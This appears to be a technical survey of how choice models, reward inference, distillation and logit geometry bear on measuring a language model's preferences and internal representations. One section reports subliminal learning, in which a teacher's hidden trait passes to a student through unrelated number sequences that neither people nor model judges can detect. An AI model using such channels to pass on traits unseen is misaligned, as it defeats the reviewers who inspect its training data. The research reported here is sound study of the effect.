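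A language model's softmax satisfies Luce's condition when a program deletes a token from a fixed list of logits. The model's choices may still violate the condition when an experimenter adds an option to the prompt, because a new prompt can change every logit.

The two models make very similar predictions. Suppose a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along the chain. The odds in each pair are 0.73/0.27, or 2.70, so a should beat c with odds of 7.31, a probability of 88%. In Thurstone's model, distances in standard deviations add up. Each pair is 0.613 standard deviations apart, so a and c are 1.226 apart, and a should win 89% of the time. An experimenter would need roughly 8,000 comparisons of each pair before the gap between these predictions reached twice its standard error.

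Lopsided pairs separate the models better. If the two percentages were 95%, Bradley–Terry would predict that c beats a once in 362 comparisons, and Thurstone would predict once in about 2,000. Few experiments with people could detect such rare upsets, but reading a language model's probabilities directly could.

### Fitting the scores

Real data rarely fit any set of scores exactly, so analysts use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times that i beat j, the computer maximises

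log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

In the Bradley–Terry solution, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The program can start with equal scores, raise the score of any option that has won more often than predicted, lower the others, and repeat until the totals match.

Suppose now that a beats b and b beats c 73% of the time, but a beats c only 70% of the time, with 100 comparisons per pair. Option a has 73 + 70 = 143 wins, b has 100 and c has 57. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.63, 0 and −0.63, which predict that a beats b 65% of the time, b beats c 65% and a beats c 78%. These predictions reproduce each option's total wins but miss the observed rate for every pair by about 8 percentage points. If Bradley–Terry were the right model, chance would produce a mismatch this large only about three times in a thousand. Thurstone's Case V fits no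 better, since it also requires a to beat c more often than a beats b.

The failure also shows up in the sum of the log-odds around the circle from a to b to c and back to a, which is 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.85 ≈ 1.14. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the probabilities exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every circle. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes the same test using products of choice frequencies. In that form, the test is the preference counterpart of quasi-symmetry in confusion tables.

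The comparisons also have to connect all the options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pairwise choices fix the difference between two options' scores only if comparisons link them, directly or through other options. If an experimenter compares foods only with foods and jobs only with jobs, the choices don't determine how the foods rank against the jobs. An option that wins every comparison causes a different problem. Raising its score always improves the fit, so its best-fitting score is infinite. Analysts usually add a penalty for large scores, and the option's estimated lead then depends partly on that penalty.

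A good overall fit is weak evidence that a scale means anything. William Revelle, who wrote an R function for fitting Thurstone's model, demonstrates this in the function's manual with 100 random orderings. The fit is "practically perfect" even though the data are meaningless, because random orderings split nearly every pair close to 50–50, and a scale with nearly equal scores predicts such splits. An analyst could detect the problem by checking whether the scale predicts comparisons left out of the fitting better than equal scores do.

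### Ideal points and attributes

A single utility scale assumes that everyone prefers the same end of it. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs dropped this assumption with a method called unfolding, which places people and options in the same space. Each person has an ideal point and prefers the options nearest to it. Suppose four party programmes, A, B, C and D, stand at 0, 2, 3 and 7 on a line from left to right. A voter at 3 ranks them C, B, A, D. Coombs pictured picking up the line like a string at the voter's ideal point, so that both sides hang down together and the options appear in order of preference from top to bottom. The analyst starts with the rankings and tries to unfold the string, which means working out where the options and ideal points lie on the line.

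Unfolding can fail, so it tests whether preferences fit on a line. Four options have 24 possible orders, and any arrangement on a line allows only seven of them. The orders also carry some information about distance. A voter who prefers C to B must be to the right of the midpoint between B and C. If the same voter prefers A to D, they must also be to the left of the midpoint between A and D. Both can be true only if the gap between C and D is larger than the gap between A and B.

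Pooling such voters can hide their preferences. If half the country ranks the programmes A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them D, C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. A Bradley–Terry scale then gives all four programmes the same score, although no voter is indifferent. To use unfolding on language models, a researcher would need several respondents, such as different models or one model in different roles.

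Conjoint measurement divides the value of an option among its attributes. Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out the theory in 1964. Their main test uses only the order of preference. Suppose someone choosing a flat prefers £900 a month and a 40-minute commute to £1,000 and 30 minutes. For them, saving the first £100 is worth more than cutting the commute from 40 minutes to 30. They also prefer £800 and 30 minutes to £900 and 20 minutes, so saving the next £100 is worth more than cutting the commute from 30 minutes to 20. If the value of a flat is the sum of a value for rent and a value for the commute, they must also prefer £800 and 40 minutes to £1,000 and 20 minutes. If they don't, they are combining the attributes in some other way. For instance, a parking space may be worth a lot with a distant flat and nothing with a central one.

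Researchers often assume that an option's value is the sum of its attributes' values, and estimate a weight for each attribute. They might find that the log-odds of choosing a flat fall by 0.01 for each extra pound of monthly rent and by 0.04 for each extra minute of travel. The exchange rate is then £4 of monthly rent per minute of travel. The questions have to vary the attributes independently. If every cheap flat in the study had a long commute, researchers couldn't separate the two weights, however many answers they collected.

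### Zero, unit and noise

The zero point of a utility scale is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data couldn't determine it, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, just as with logits. A score of −2 therefore doesn't mean the respondent dislikes an option, and an option scored 4 isn't twice as good as one scored 2. An experimenter can add the option "nothing changes" and set its score to zero, so that a negative score means the respondent would rather keep things as they are.

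The unit is harder to deal with. Doubling every scale value and every dispersion in Thurstone's formula doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so no probability changes. The choices therefore can't distinguish a respondent with strong preferences and a lot of noise from one with weak preferences and little noise. Analysts get round this by setting the dispersion to 1, and Bradley–Terry assumes a fixed amount of noise. If one language model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, its preferences may be stronger, or its answers may just be less noisy. Halving the temperature of a model that answers with a single letter also doubles the spread.

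Ratios between utility gaps don't depend on the scale's unit, and neither do exchange rates. If the gap between a and b is twice the gap between b and c, it is twice as large in any unit. If noisier answers halved both weights in the example of the flats, a minute would still be worth £4.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tries to measure consistency separately from utility. The respondent assigns each option an expected utility, and softmax applied to α times these utilities gives the choice probabilities. An α of zero means random choice, and a very large α means almost always taking the best option. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of α and the differences in utility, so Helzner sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This makes α measurable, but only relative to those two outcomes. A respondent who cares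 little about the difference between the best and worst outcomes will have a low α even if the noise is small.

Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs as well as values. Someone may decline a bet because they don't value the prize or because they think they will lose. Gambles with stated probabilities remove this ambiguity and make utilities identifiable in principle. In Helzner's simulations, however, replacing some of the uncertain choices with such gambles narrowed the utility estimates by less than 1%. Even when utilities are identifiable, estimating them precisely can take far more data than any ordinary experiment provides.

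Response times may also help measure strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses them because people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Some people are fast at everything, so the method compares response times only within one person or another uniform group. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match a standard Bradley–Terry fit. The gain depends on speed reflecting strength of preference rather than, say, how long the options take to read.

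### Near-duplicate options

A famous counterexample to Luce's condition goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. A commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1:1, and the red bus is just as attractive as the blue one, so the rule gives each of the three a probability of one third. But the colour of a bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less, so, as *Debreu's choice model* explains, the car should keep its half and the blue bus should lose half of its share to the red one. The odds of the car over the blue bus therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

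This problem appears only when all three options are offered together. In pairwise comparisons, the car splits evenly with each bus and the buses split evenly with each other, so three equal scores fit perfectly. The problem arises because the buses share most of their random part, while Luce's rule corresponds to independent random parts. Whatever makes the commuter want a bus on a given day favours both buses.

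Economists often use a nested model, in which the commuter first chooses between car and bus and then chooses a bus. They still have to decide which options belong together, or estimate the correlations between options from choices among three or more options. If a researcher offers one environmental charity and five nearly identical medical ones and counts first choices, the results will underrate each medical charity unless the analysis accounts for their similarity.

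### One noisy chooser or many consistent ones

Thurstone first stated the law for a single observer making the same comparison many times. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he applied it to a group whose members each judged a pair once, so the spread in the formula also includes disagreement between people. He thought it safe to assume a normal spread across a group as long as prejudices didn't divide it "in some curious way".

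Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how much can depend on this. If 60% of answers favour A over B, everyone may choose A with a probability of 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest always choose B. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. No single scale fits, because KitKat should beat fruit snacks by more than it beats M&M's. An analyst might conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the figures also fit a population in which nobody hesitates:

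| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

Such a mixture can also produce the invented percentages of 73, 73 and 70. It can even produce a cycle in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a, although every individual has a consistent order.

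Si shows that a mixture of tastes can't explain every pattern of choices. If a beats b 90% of the time and b beats c 90% of the time, but a beats c only 60% of the time, some pairs must be harder to compare than others. Still, in both experiments that Si reanalysed, one on snacks and one on the similarity of images, differences between people explained the departures from a single scale well.

A language model might be a mixture too, if each run takes up a different line of reasoning or a different character. Repeating one question can't reveal this. Asking several questions within a run might, because a mixture of consistent choosers would give answers that are consistent with each other within a run but differ between runs. The experimenter would then have to make sure that earlier answers weren't influencing later ones.

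Even someone who accepts that the choices come from a mixture may be unable to find out which mixture. In the most general random utility model, there is a probability for every possible ranking of the options. Henry Block and Jacob Marschak derived inequalities in 1960 that any such mixture must satisfy, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that choices satisfying them always fit at least one mixture. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that they may fit more than one. Here are two populations with four options, ranked from best to worst:

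| Population | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

In both populations, everyone prefers a and b to c and d, and each pair divides people evenly. In population 1, the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in population 2 they prefer d to c. The share choosing each option is still the same in both populations for every menu. If the menu contains both a and b, each gets half the choices. If it contains only one of them, everyone chooses it. If it contains only c and d, each gets half. These shares therefore can't show whether a view on one issue goes with a view on another. To find that out, we would need to link each person's answers on the two pairs.

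Stronger assumptions about preferences can also make the mixture identifiable. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, explains a 2006 result by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer for people who maximise expected utility. Suppose the prizes are £0, £50 and £100, and set the utility of £0 to 0 and that of £100 to 1. The only unknown is each person's utility for £50. Someone choosing between £50 for certain and a 60% chance of £100 takes the £50 if its utility is above 0.6. So if 70% of people take the £50, 70% have a utility for it above 0.6. Varying the chance from 0% to 100% gives the whole distribution of utilities. With more prizes, the distribution can be recovered by comparing many different gambles.

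Lin then relaxes the assumption of expected utility. The mixture remains identifiable if people are also averse to disappointment, which adds one number per person to the model. Under weighted expected utility, another modest extension, it is identifiable with three prizes but not with four or more. Two theories that look about equally close to expected utility can therefore differ in whether choices identify the mixture.

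### Hidden differences and conflicting priorities

A 50–50 split may mean that two options are equally good, or that the respondent can't see the difference. Xing, whose subject is people rating the answers of AI systems, separates these with the formula

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The default covers habits such as picking the first or the more fluent answer. If there is no default and attention is the same for every pair, the Bradley–Terry scores are the true values in a different unit. If attention varies, the scores can rank the options in the wrong order.

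In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. In one version, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time, because people easily notice what is wrong with C beside B but mostly miss it beside A. The better option wins a majority in every pair. But in 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times in total and A wins 120 times, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

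Xing also proves, more generally, that for any set of true values and any amounts of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the observed percentages exactly. Without some limit on the defaults, choices therefore can't rule out any ranking. If the defaults are zero, the majority choice in each comparison is the better option, but the choices don't determine how much better it is. Recovering the sizes of these gaps requires evidence about attention, and Xing uses a perceptual experiment to show that response times and eye movements can provide some. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI systems, contain more circularity than sampling error can explain. This is consistent with uneven attention, but a mix of voters with different tastes could also produce it.

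A respondent may also have several priorities and no settled way of combining them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider someone who has to say whom a runaway trolley should spare. The person may be torn between their mother and 1,000 strangers, but indifferent between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. If forced to choose, they may answer almost at random in both cases, and Bradley–Terry would then give the two options in each pair nearly equal scores.

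Other priorities concern the whole set of decisions. Someone may want a rule for trolley problems to spare men and women equally often. That priority gives no reason to save the man or the woman in any single decision, so asking about one decision can't reveal it. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single decisions carry no information about the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the researcher knows that such priorities might exist. Standard models such as Bradley–Terry correspond exactly to the special case in which every priority applies to each decision separately and all the priorities combine into one score.

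Their main remedy is to let people say they are undecided. In simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities. Each simulated priority concerned a single known feature of the options, so the result may not hold for vaguer values. For priorities about the whole rule, they suggest asking people to state them in words and then using the comparisons to learn how much each one counts.

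### Can behaviour separate values from the way of choosing?

All these models assume that a respondent tends to choose what it values more. Even under this assumption, different values can lead to the same sequence of decisions. Suppose a person who doesn't discount the future enters and leaves a series of rooms. Paying them £10 to enter a room and charging them £10 to leave it wouldn't change their route, so their behaviour can't show whether they value being let into the room. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, behaviour in one environment determines a reward function, which is a score for each action in each situation, except for adjustments of this kind.

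Rewards can predict behaviour perfectly without explaining it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an analyst can always set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. Softmax then reproduces the behaviour exactly, but the rewards only restate it. Experiments in new environments can help, because rewards that fit equally well in one environment may predict different behaviour in another. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that used several environments, or several experts, for this purpose. It also helps to know the rewards already. For example, a professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so an analyst can use the player's serves to infer which serves the player believes work.

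Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people choose what they value. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. They assume an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and prove that any reward function still fits this behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This holds because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the observed behaviour.

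Someone who always chooses coffee over tea might value coffee and choose well, value nothing and follow a fixed habit, or hate coffee and always choose what they value least. All three explanations predict the same choices, and new environments can't distinguish them, because the observer already knows what the person does in every environment. A fitted utility scale is ambiguous in the same way, because reversing the sign of every score and assuming that the respondent favours lower scores leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged.

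Mistakes of this kind could make a machine fall far short when it tries to satisfy the person's preferences. Whatever it does, its shortfall will be at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that if two possible worlds produce the same data but call for different actions, any method that relies on those data alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

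Choosing the simplest account may not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards, and they conjecture that the reasonable account is longer than the strange ones. Each strange account needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, while a reasonable account has to specify every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

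This part of the argument is weaker than the theorem. Human biases are complicated, but the shortest program for human behaviour also has to produce their effects, so their complexity doesn't show that a reasonable account is longer than that program. If the brain contains something like values and a planning process, describing them may be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, and the strange accounts would have to include that description too. But this objection doesn't settle the sign of the rewards. Reversing both the rewards and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the original and reversed accounts are about equally simple, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

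A possible objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. A "law" stating that whatever happened had to happen fits all of history, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in science. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by Armstrong, replies that two theories with identical predictions are equally good for prediction. With preferences, the choice between them matters, because someone who wants to help a coffee drinker should act differently depending on whether that person loves or hates coffee. This is a good reply for prediction, but physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and for that they also need the right law.

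People infer one another's wants and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a sensible choice. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another follow-up by Armstrong, adds that a good account of someone's preferences is not the same as a good way to predict their behavior, although the two often feel the same. If a researcher assumes that a respondent would rather see a patient cured than dead, other things being equal, that one comparison is enough to fix the sign of a Bradley–Terry scale. This assumption is easy to accept for people, but for a language model it is an open question whether choosing "cured" reflects a value or a pattern in its training text.

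Evidence from inside the chooser may help where behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has very strong cards and calls his bet, although he is betting as if he had the one hand that beats hers. She may want the money and be judging by her cards, which suggest that she will win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she loves him, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would distinguish the two, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. The researcher would still have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability.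 Researchers who look for values inside a language model have the same difficulty, and the model's internal quantities have no names.

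## What full token probabilities reveal about internal representations

A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its internal representation. In its last step, it uses a known formula to calculate the probability of every possible next token from this list. Someone who can read all the probabilities might therefore be able to recover the representation. This is only worth trying if the probabilities of the unchosen tokens contain structure as well as noise, and the first evidence that they do came from image classifiers.

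### Learning from the wrong answers

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted a small, fast network that performed almost as well as a large, slow one. Developers usually train an image classifier on hard labels, which mark one class as correct and all the others as equally wrong. Hinton and colleagues instead trained the small network, the student, to match the probabilities that the large one, the teacher, gave to every class. These probabilities are called soft labels, and the method is called knowledge distillation. A good network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it should do so far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot.

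Much of the information lies in ratios between tiny probabilities. A teacher network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and reverse those probabilities for another 2. The first 2 presumably looks more like a 3. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on a student's training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the softmax temperature in both networks. At a temperature of 20, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 shrinks to about 1.4 to 1.

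On a standard test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 errors when it trained on hard labels alone, and 74 when it also matched the teacher's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The student could only have learned about the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

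Hinton and colleagues also grouped the 15,000 labels of a large photograph collection by which ones a network tended to predict together. One group contained bridges, suspension bridges, viaducts and chimneys. The chimneys are probably there because of how they look, so labels that are predicted together may not be the same kind of thing.

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, studied only the probabilities a network gave to classes it didn't choose. For each predicted class in a 200-class dataset, they averaged the soft labels and set the predicted class's own probability to zero. The remaining probabilities formed clusters that matched branches of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Qin and colleagues judged the match by eye, so it is only suggestive.

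The researchers also tested how far down the ranked list of probabilities the structure goes. They swapped one class's probability with that of the least likely class and trained a new student on the altered labels. Swaps near the top did serious damage, while swaps further down made little difference. But the lower probabilities may still matter together. A student needed about 10 images per class to match a briefly trained teacher when it had all 200 probabilities, and about 40 when it had only the top 32.

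### Soft labels from people

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected soft labels from people, because a teacher network's similarities may be wrong. They gathered 511,400 judgments of 10,000 small, blurry photographs, about 51 per photograph, and used the share of people who chose each class as its probability. Networks trained on these labels generalised better than networks trained on hard labels, with 51.4% accuracy rather than 49.4% on photographs quite unlike the training set. Their second guesses also matched people's second choices more often.

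Such labels can also produce a map. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) assumed that the probability of a class decays exponentially with a picture's distance from the class's centre, much as Shepard had proposed for confusions. Under this assumption, soft labels imply many triplet judgments. If a picture is more likely to be a cat than a ship, it is closer to the centre of "cat" than to the centre of "ship". If "cat" is more likely for one picture than for another, the first picture is closer to the centre of "cat". For 100 pictures in 10 equal classes, soft labels give 54,000 such comparisons and hard labels give 9,900.

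Sucholutsky and colleagues used scaling to turn the comparisons for 200 ambiguous photographs into maps, which they checked against 49,500 human similarity ratings. As the labels spread their probability more widely, the maps matched the ratings better up to a point, then worse. The most widely spread labels, for which people had rated every class on a slider, were also the noisiest. Spreading some probability evenly over the wrong classes didn't help, so the improvement depended on which alternatives people favoured, not just on how widely the probability was spread.

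### Preferences hidden in numbers

Distillation can transfer a preference too, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as by instructing it to love cats, and collect its responses to unrelated requests. They train a student on the requests and responses, without the instruction, and then ask the student about the trait.

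In the version that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes, the teacher prefers owls and continues short sequences of numbers. After training on these numbers, the student names owls when asked about animals and even mentions them in answers to everyday questions. Neither a human reader nor a language model judge can find more than a slight trace of the preference in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer in models that process images as well as text.

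*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, a small base model, so it doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant. The preference transferred in fewer training steps when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities than when it saw only the tokens the teacher had produced. The probabilities of the unchosen tokens therefore held extra information about the preference, even though each token was a possible continuation of text unrelated to animals.

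A reader probably can't see the preference in the numbers because they don't express it in any shared code. Transfer is most consistent when the student and teacher derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to the weights of both, which made transfer 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. Noise has no meaning, so this suggests the signal depends on incidental details of the teacher's weights.

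This result is mixed for measuring values. A preference can alter probabilities far from the topic it concerns, so a model's outputs contain more information about its preferences than its answers to direct questions do. But the student's picking up the preference doesn't give the researcher a way to read it from the numbers, so the researcher still has to ask the student which animal it likes. Direct questions can also miss differences between teachers. In the Pythia experiments, the way the researchers wrote a preference into a teacher's training data affected the teacher's next-token probabilities in ways that its measured preference didn't capture.

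### What equal probabilities determine

Let f(x) be a language model's representation of a prompt x, and let g(y) be the vector the model stores for token y. In its final step, the model computes the logit of each token y as the dot product f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Suppose two such models have the same vocabulary and number of dimensions, and give every token the same probability after every prompt. If one model's vectors are diverse enough, the two models' representations differ only by an invertible linear map. This property is called linear identifiability. The vectors are diverse enough if the prompt vectors span every dimension of the space and the differences between token vectors do too. Roeder and colleagues proved this result in 2021, and *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*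 (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

The proof compares each token with a reference token y₀. The log-odds of a token y against y₀ are the difference between their logits, f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]. In a space of d dimensions, diversity guarantees d tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Their log-odds give d linear equations in the d coordinates of f(x), which determine f(x). The second model has the same log-odds, and they are linear in its own representation. The first model's representation is therefore a linear function of the second's, and the function is the same for every prompt.

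Probabilities can't determine more than this. Take any invertible matrix A, replace every f(x) with A f(x), and replace every g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. The new logit is

(A f)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

which is the same as the old one, so every probability is unchanged. Distances and angles between the prompt vectors can change a great deal, though. In this invented example, the second model multiplies the second coordinate of every prompt vector by 4 and divides the second coordinate of every token vector by 4. The vector for the token "wings" is (1, 2) in the first model and (1, 0.5) in the second.

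| Subject of the prompt | Vector in model 1 | Vector in model 2 | Logit of "wings" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (4, 4) | (4, 16) | 12 |
| Penguin | (4, 2) | (4, 8) | 8 |
| Bat | (1, 4) | (1, 16) | 9 |

In model 1, the robin is 2 units from the penguin and 3 from the bat. In model 2, it is 8 from the penguin and 3 from the bat. Cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors, also puts the robin closer to the penguin in model 1 and to the bat in model 2. The robin's cosine is 0.95 with the penguin and 0.86 with the bat in model 1, but 0.976 and 0.983 in model 2. No experiment on the outputs could tell the two models apart. This ambiguity is more serious than the rotation of a scaled map, which does not change any distances.

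### Linear properties that survive

An invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel. So if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one diverse model, it is parallel in every diverse model with the same probabilities and number of dimensions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) show in *All or None* that when the steps are parallel, the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" must be the same multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" after every prompt. An experimenter could check this without seeing any vectors.

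If a linear probe works in one diverse model, a matching probe exists in every equivalent model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates that predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is in English. When the matrix A maps the first model's representations to the second's, the weights A⁻ᵀw give the same predictions in the second model as the weights w give in the first.

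Marconato and colleagues also cover models that aren't diverse or have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose prompt vectors have three coordinates, but all the differences between token vectors lie in a plane. The part of a prompt vector perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect the probabilities, so two models with identical outputs can differ there in any way, including non-linearly. Linear identifiability then holds only for the parts that affect the probabilities. Under suitable conditions on those parts, a linear property such as probing holds either in all the equivalent models or in none. Steps that are parallel in one model may be parallel in another only within the parts that affect the probabilities.

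These results apply only to the last representation before softmax. Two models with entirely different architectures could produce the same probabilities, and their earlier layers might organise concepts quite differently.

An analyst who wants a map can avoid choosing A by measuring distances between lists of logits instead of between representations. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the average logit from every logit and treats the result as a point with one coordinate per token. Both models in the example have the same logits, so these distances are the same too. But the distances give every token equal weight, so ten thousand obscure tokens together count for far more than "wings" and "feathers". Different weights would produce a different map, and the probabilities don't show which weights are right for a map of animals.

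### Close is not always close enough

Two separately trained models never assign exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent representations. Nielsen and colleagues found that whether they do depends on how "nearly" is defined.

The usual measure of how much two models' predictions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the difference between their log-probabilities, weighting each token by its probability in the first model, so unlikely tokens barely affect it. If a token has a probability of one in a million in the first model and one in a billion in the second, its log-odds against the other tokens differ by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000006. Earlier work by Nielsen and colleagues showed that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map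 brings their representations close together.

The 2026 paper proves that a different measure, the logit distance, does provide a guarantee. It is the distance between the two models' lists of centred logits, with its square averaged over prompts. If d is the logit distance, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

The mean canonical correlation is 1 when one set of vectors is an exact linear function of the other. Here m is the number of dimensions, and μ measures how much the first model's logits vary in the weakest of the m directions they use. The guarantee is poor when μ is small, because a small difference in logits can then correspond to a large difference in the representation along that direction.

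A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability is ever below some value τ:

d² ≤ [ 4(ln τ)² / τ ] × KL divergence

With 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most one in 100,000. Even in that best case, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000002 to guarantee that d² is less than 1. Ordinary training doesn't get it nearly that low.

Nielsen and colleagues also found this difference in experiments. They trained teacher networks to identify 33 kinds of bird and an attribute of each picture, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained student networks to match only the teachers' probabilities for the kinds of bird, by minimising either the KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance. They tested whether a linear probe could recover the attribute from each network's representation.

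| Network | Accuracy on kind of bird | Accuracy on attribute | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right about 3% of the time. All the students named the birds as well as their teachers did, but the ones trained on KL divergence lost nearly all of the linear information about the attribute. That information was apparently in the logits of unlikely birds. These were small image classifiers, and Nielsen and colleagues have yet to run the experiment on language models. Other researchers have sometimes found strong linear similarity between models with ordinary training, so something besides similar probabilities, perhaps early training, may make representations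 similar.

Training barely constrains the logits of unlikely tokens, so they are a poor basis for mapping a model's internal representations. Hinton and colleagues noted that very negative logits may be noisy for this reason. When they trained a student model far too small to reproduce everything in its teacher, they got the best results with moderate temperatures, which largely ignore those logits. Giving unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones may therefore add a lot of noise to the map, though leaving them out may lose real structure. Experimenters who count sampled answers, or who use a service that returns only the top few tokens, can't measure the logit distance over all tokens in any case.

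### Tables of logits across many prompts

The logits at one position cover only the next token. To cover later tokens, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables in which each row is an opening piece of text and each column pairs a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's centred logit after the opening and the continuation. They used up to 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations, and kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation.

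The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows that can be combined in weighted sums to produce all the others. When the columns cover only the next token, the rank can't exceed the number of dimensions in the model's hidden vectors, because each logit is a dot product of two vectors of that length. The formula for a single token doesn't force the rank to stay low when the columns include longer continuations, but Golowich and colleagues found that low-rank tables approximated the full ones across a wide range of models.

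They measured this with singular values, which give the size of each independent pattern in a table, from largest to smallest. In OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536. When the exponent is above 0.5, the rank needed for a given accuracy stays fixed however large the table grows, but when it is below 0.5, that rank grows with the table. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

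The rank is low only relative to the table's enormous size. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers found that the average error for OLMo2-1b fell roughly in proportion to 1/rank^0.1. If that pattern continues, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. They also proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a model of approximately low logit rank by querying its logits, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than it did for OLMo2-1b.

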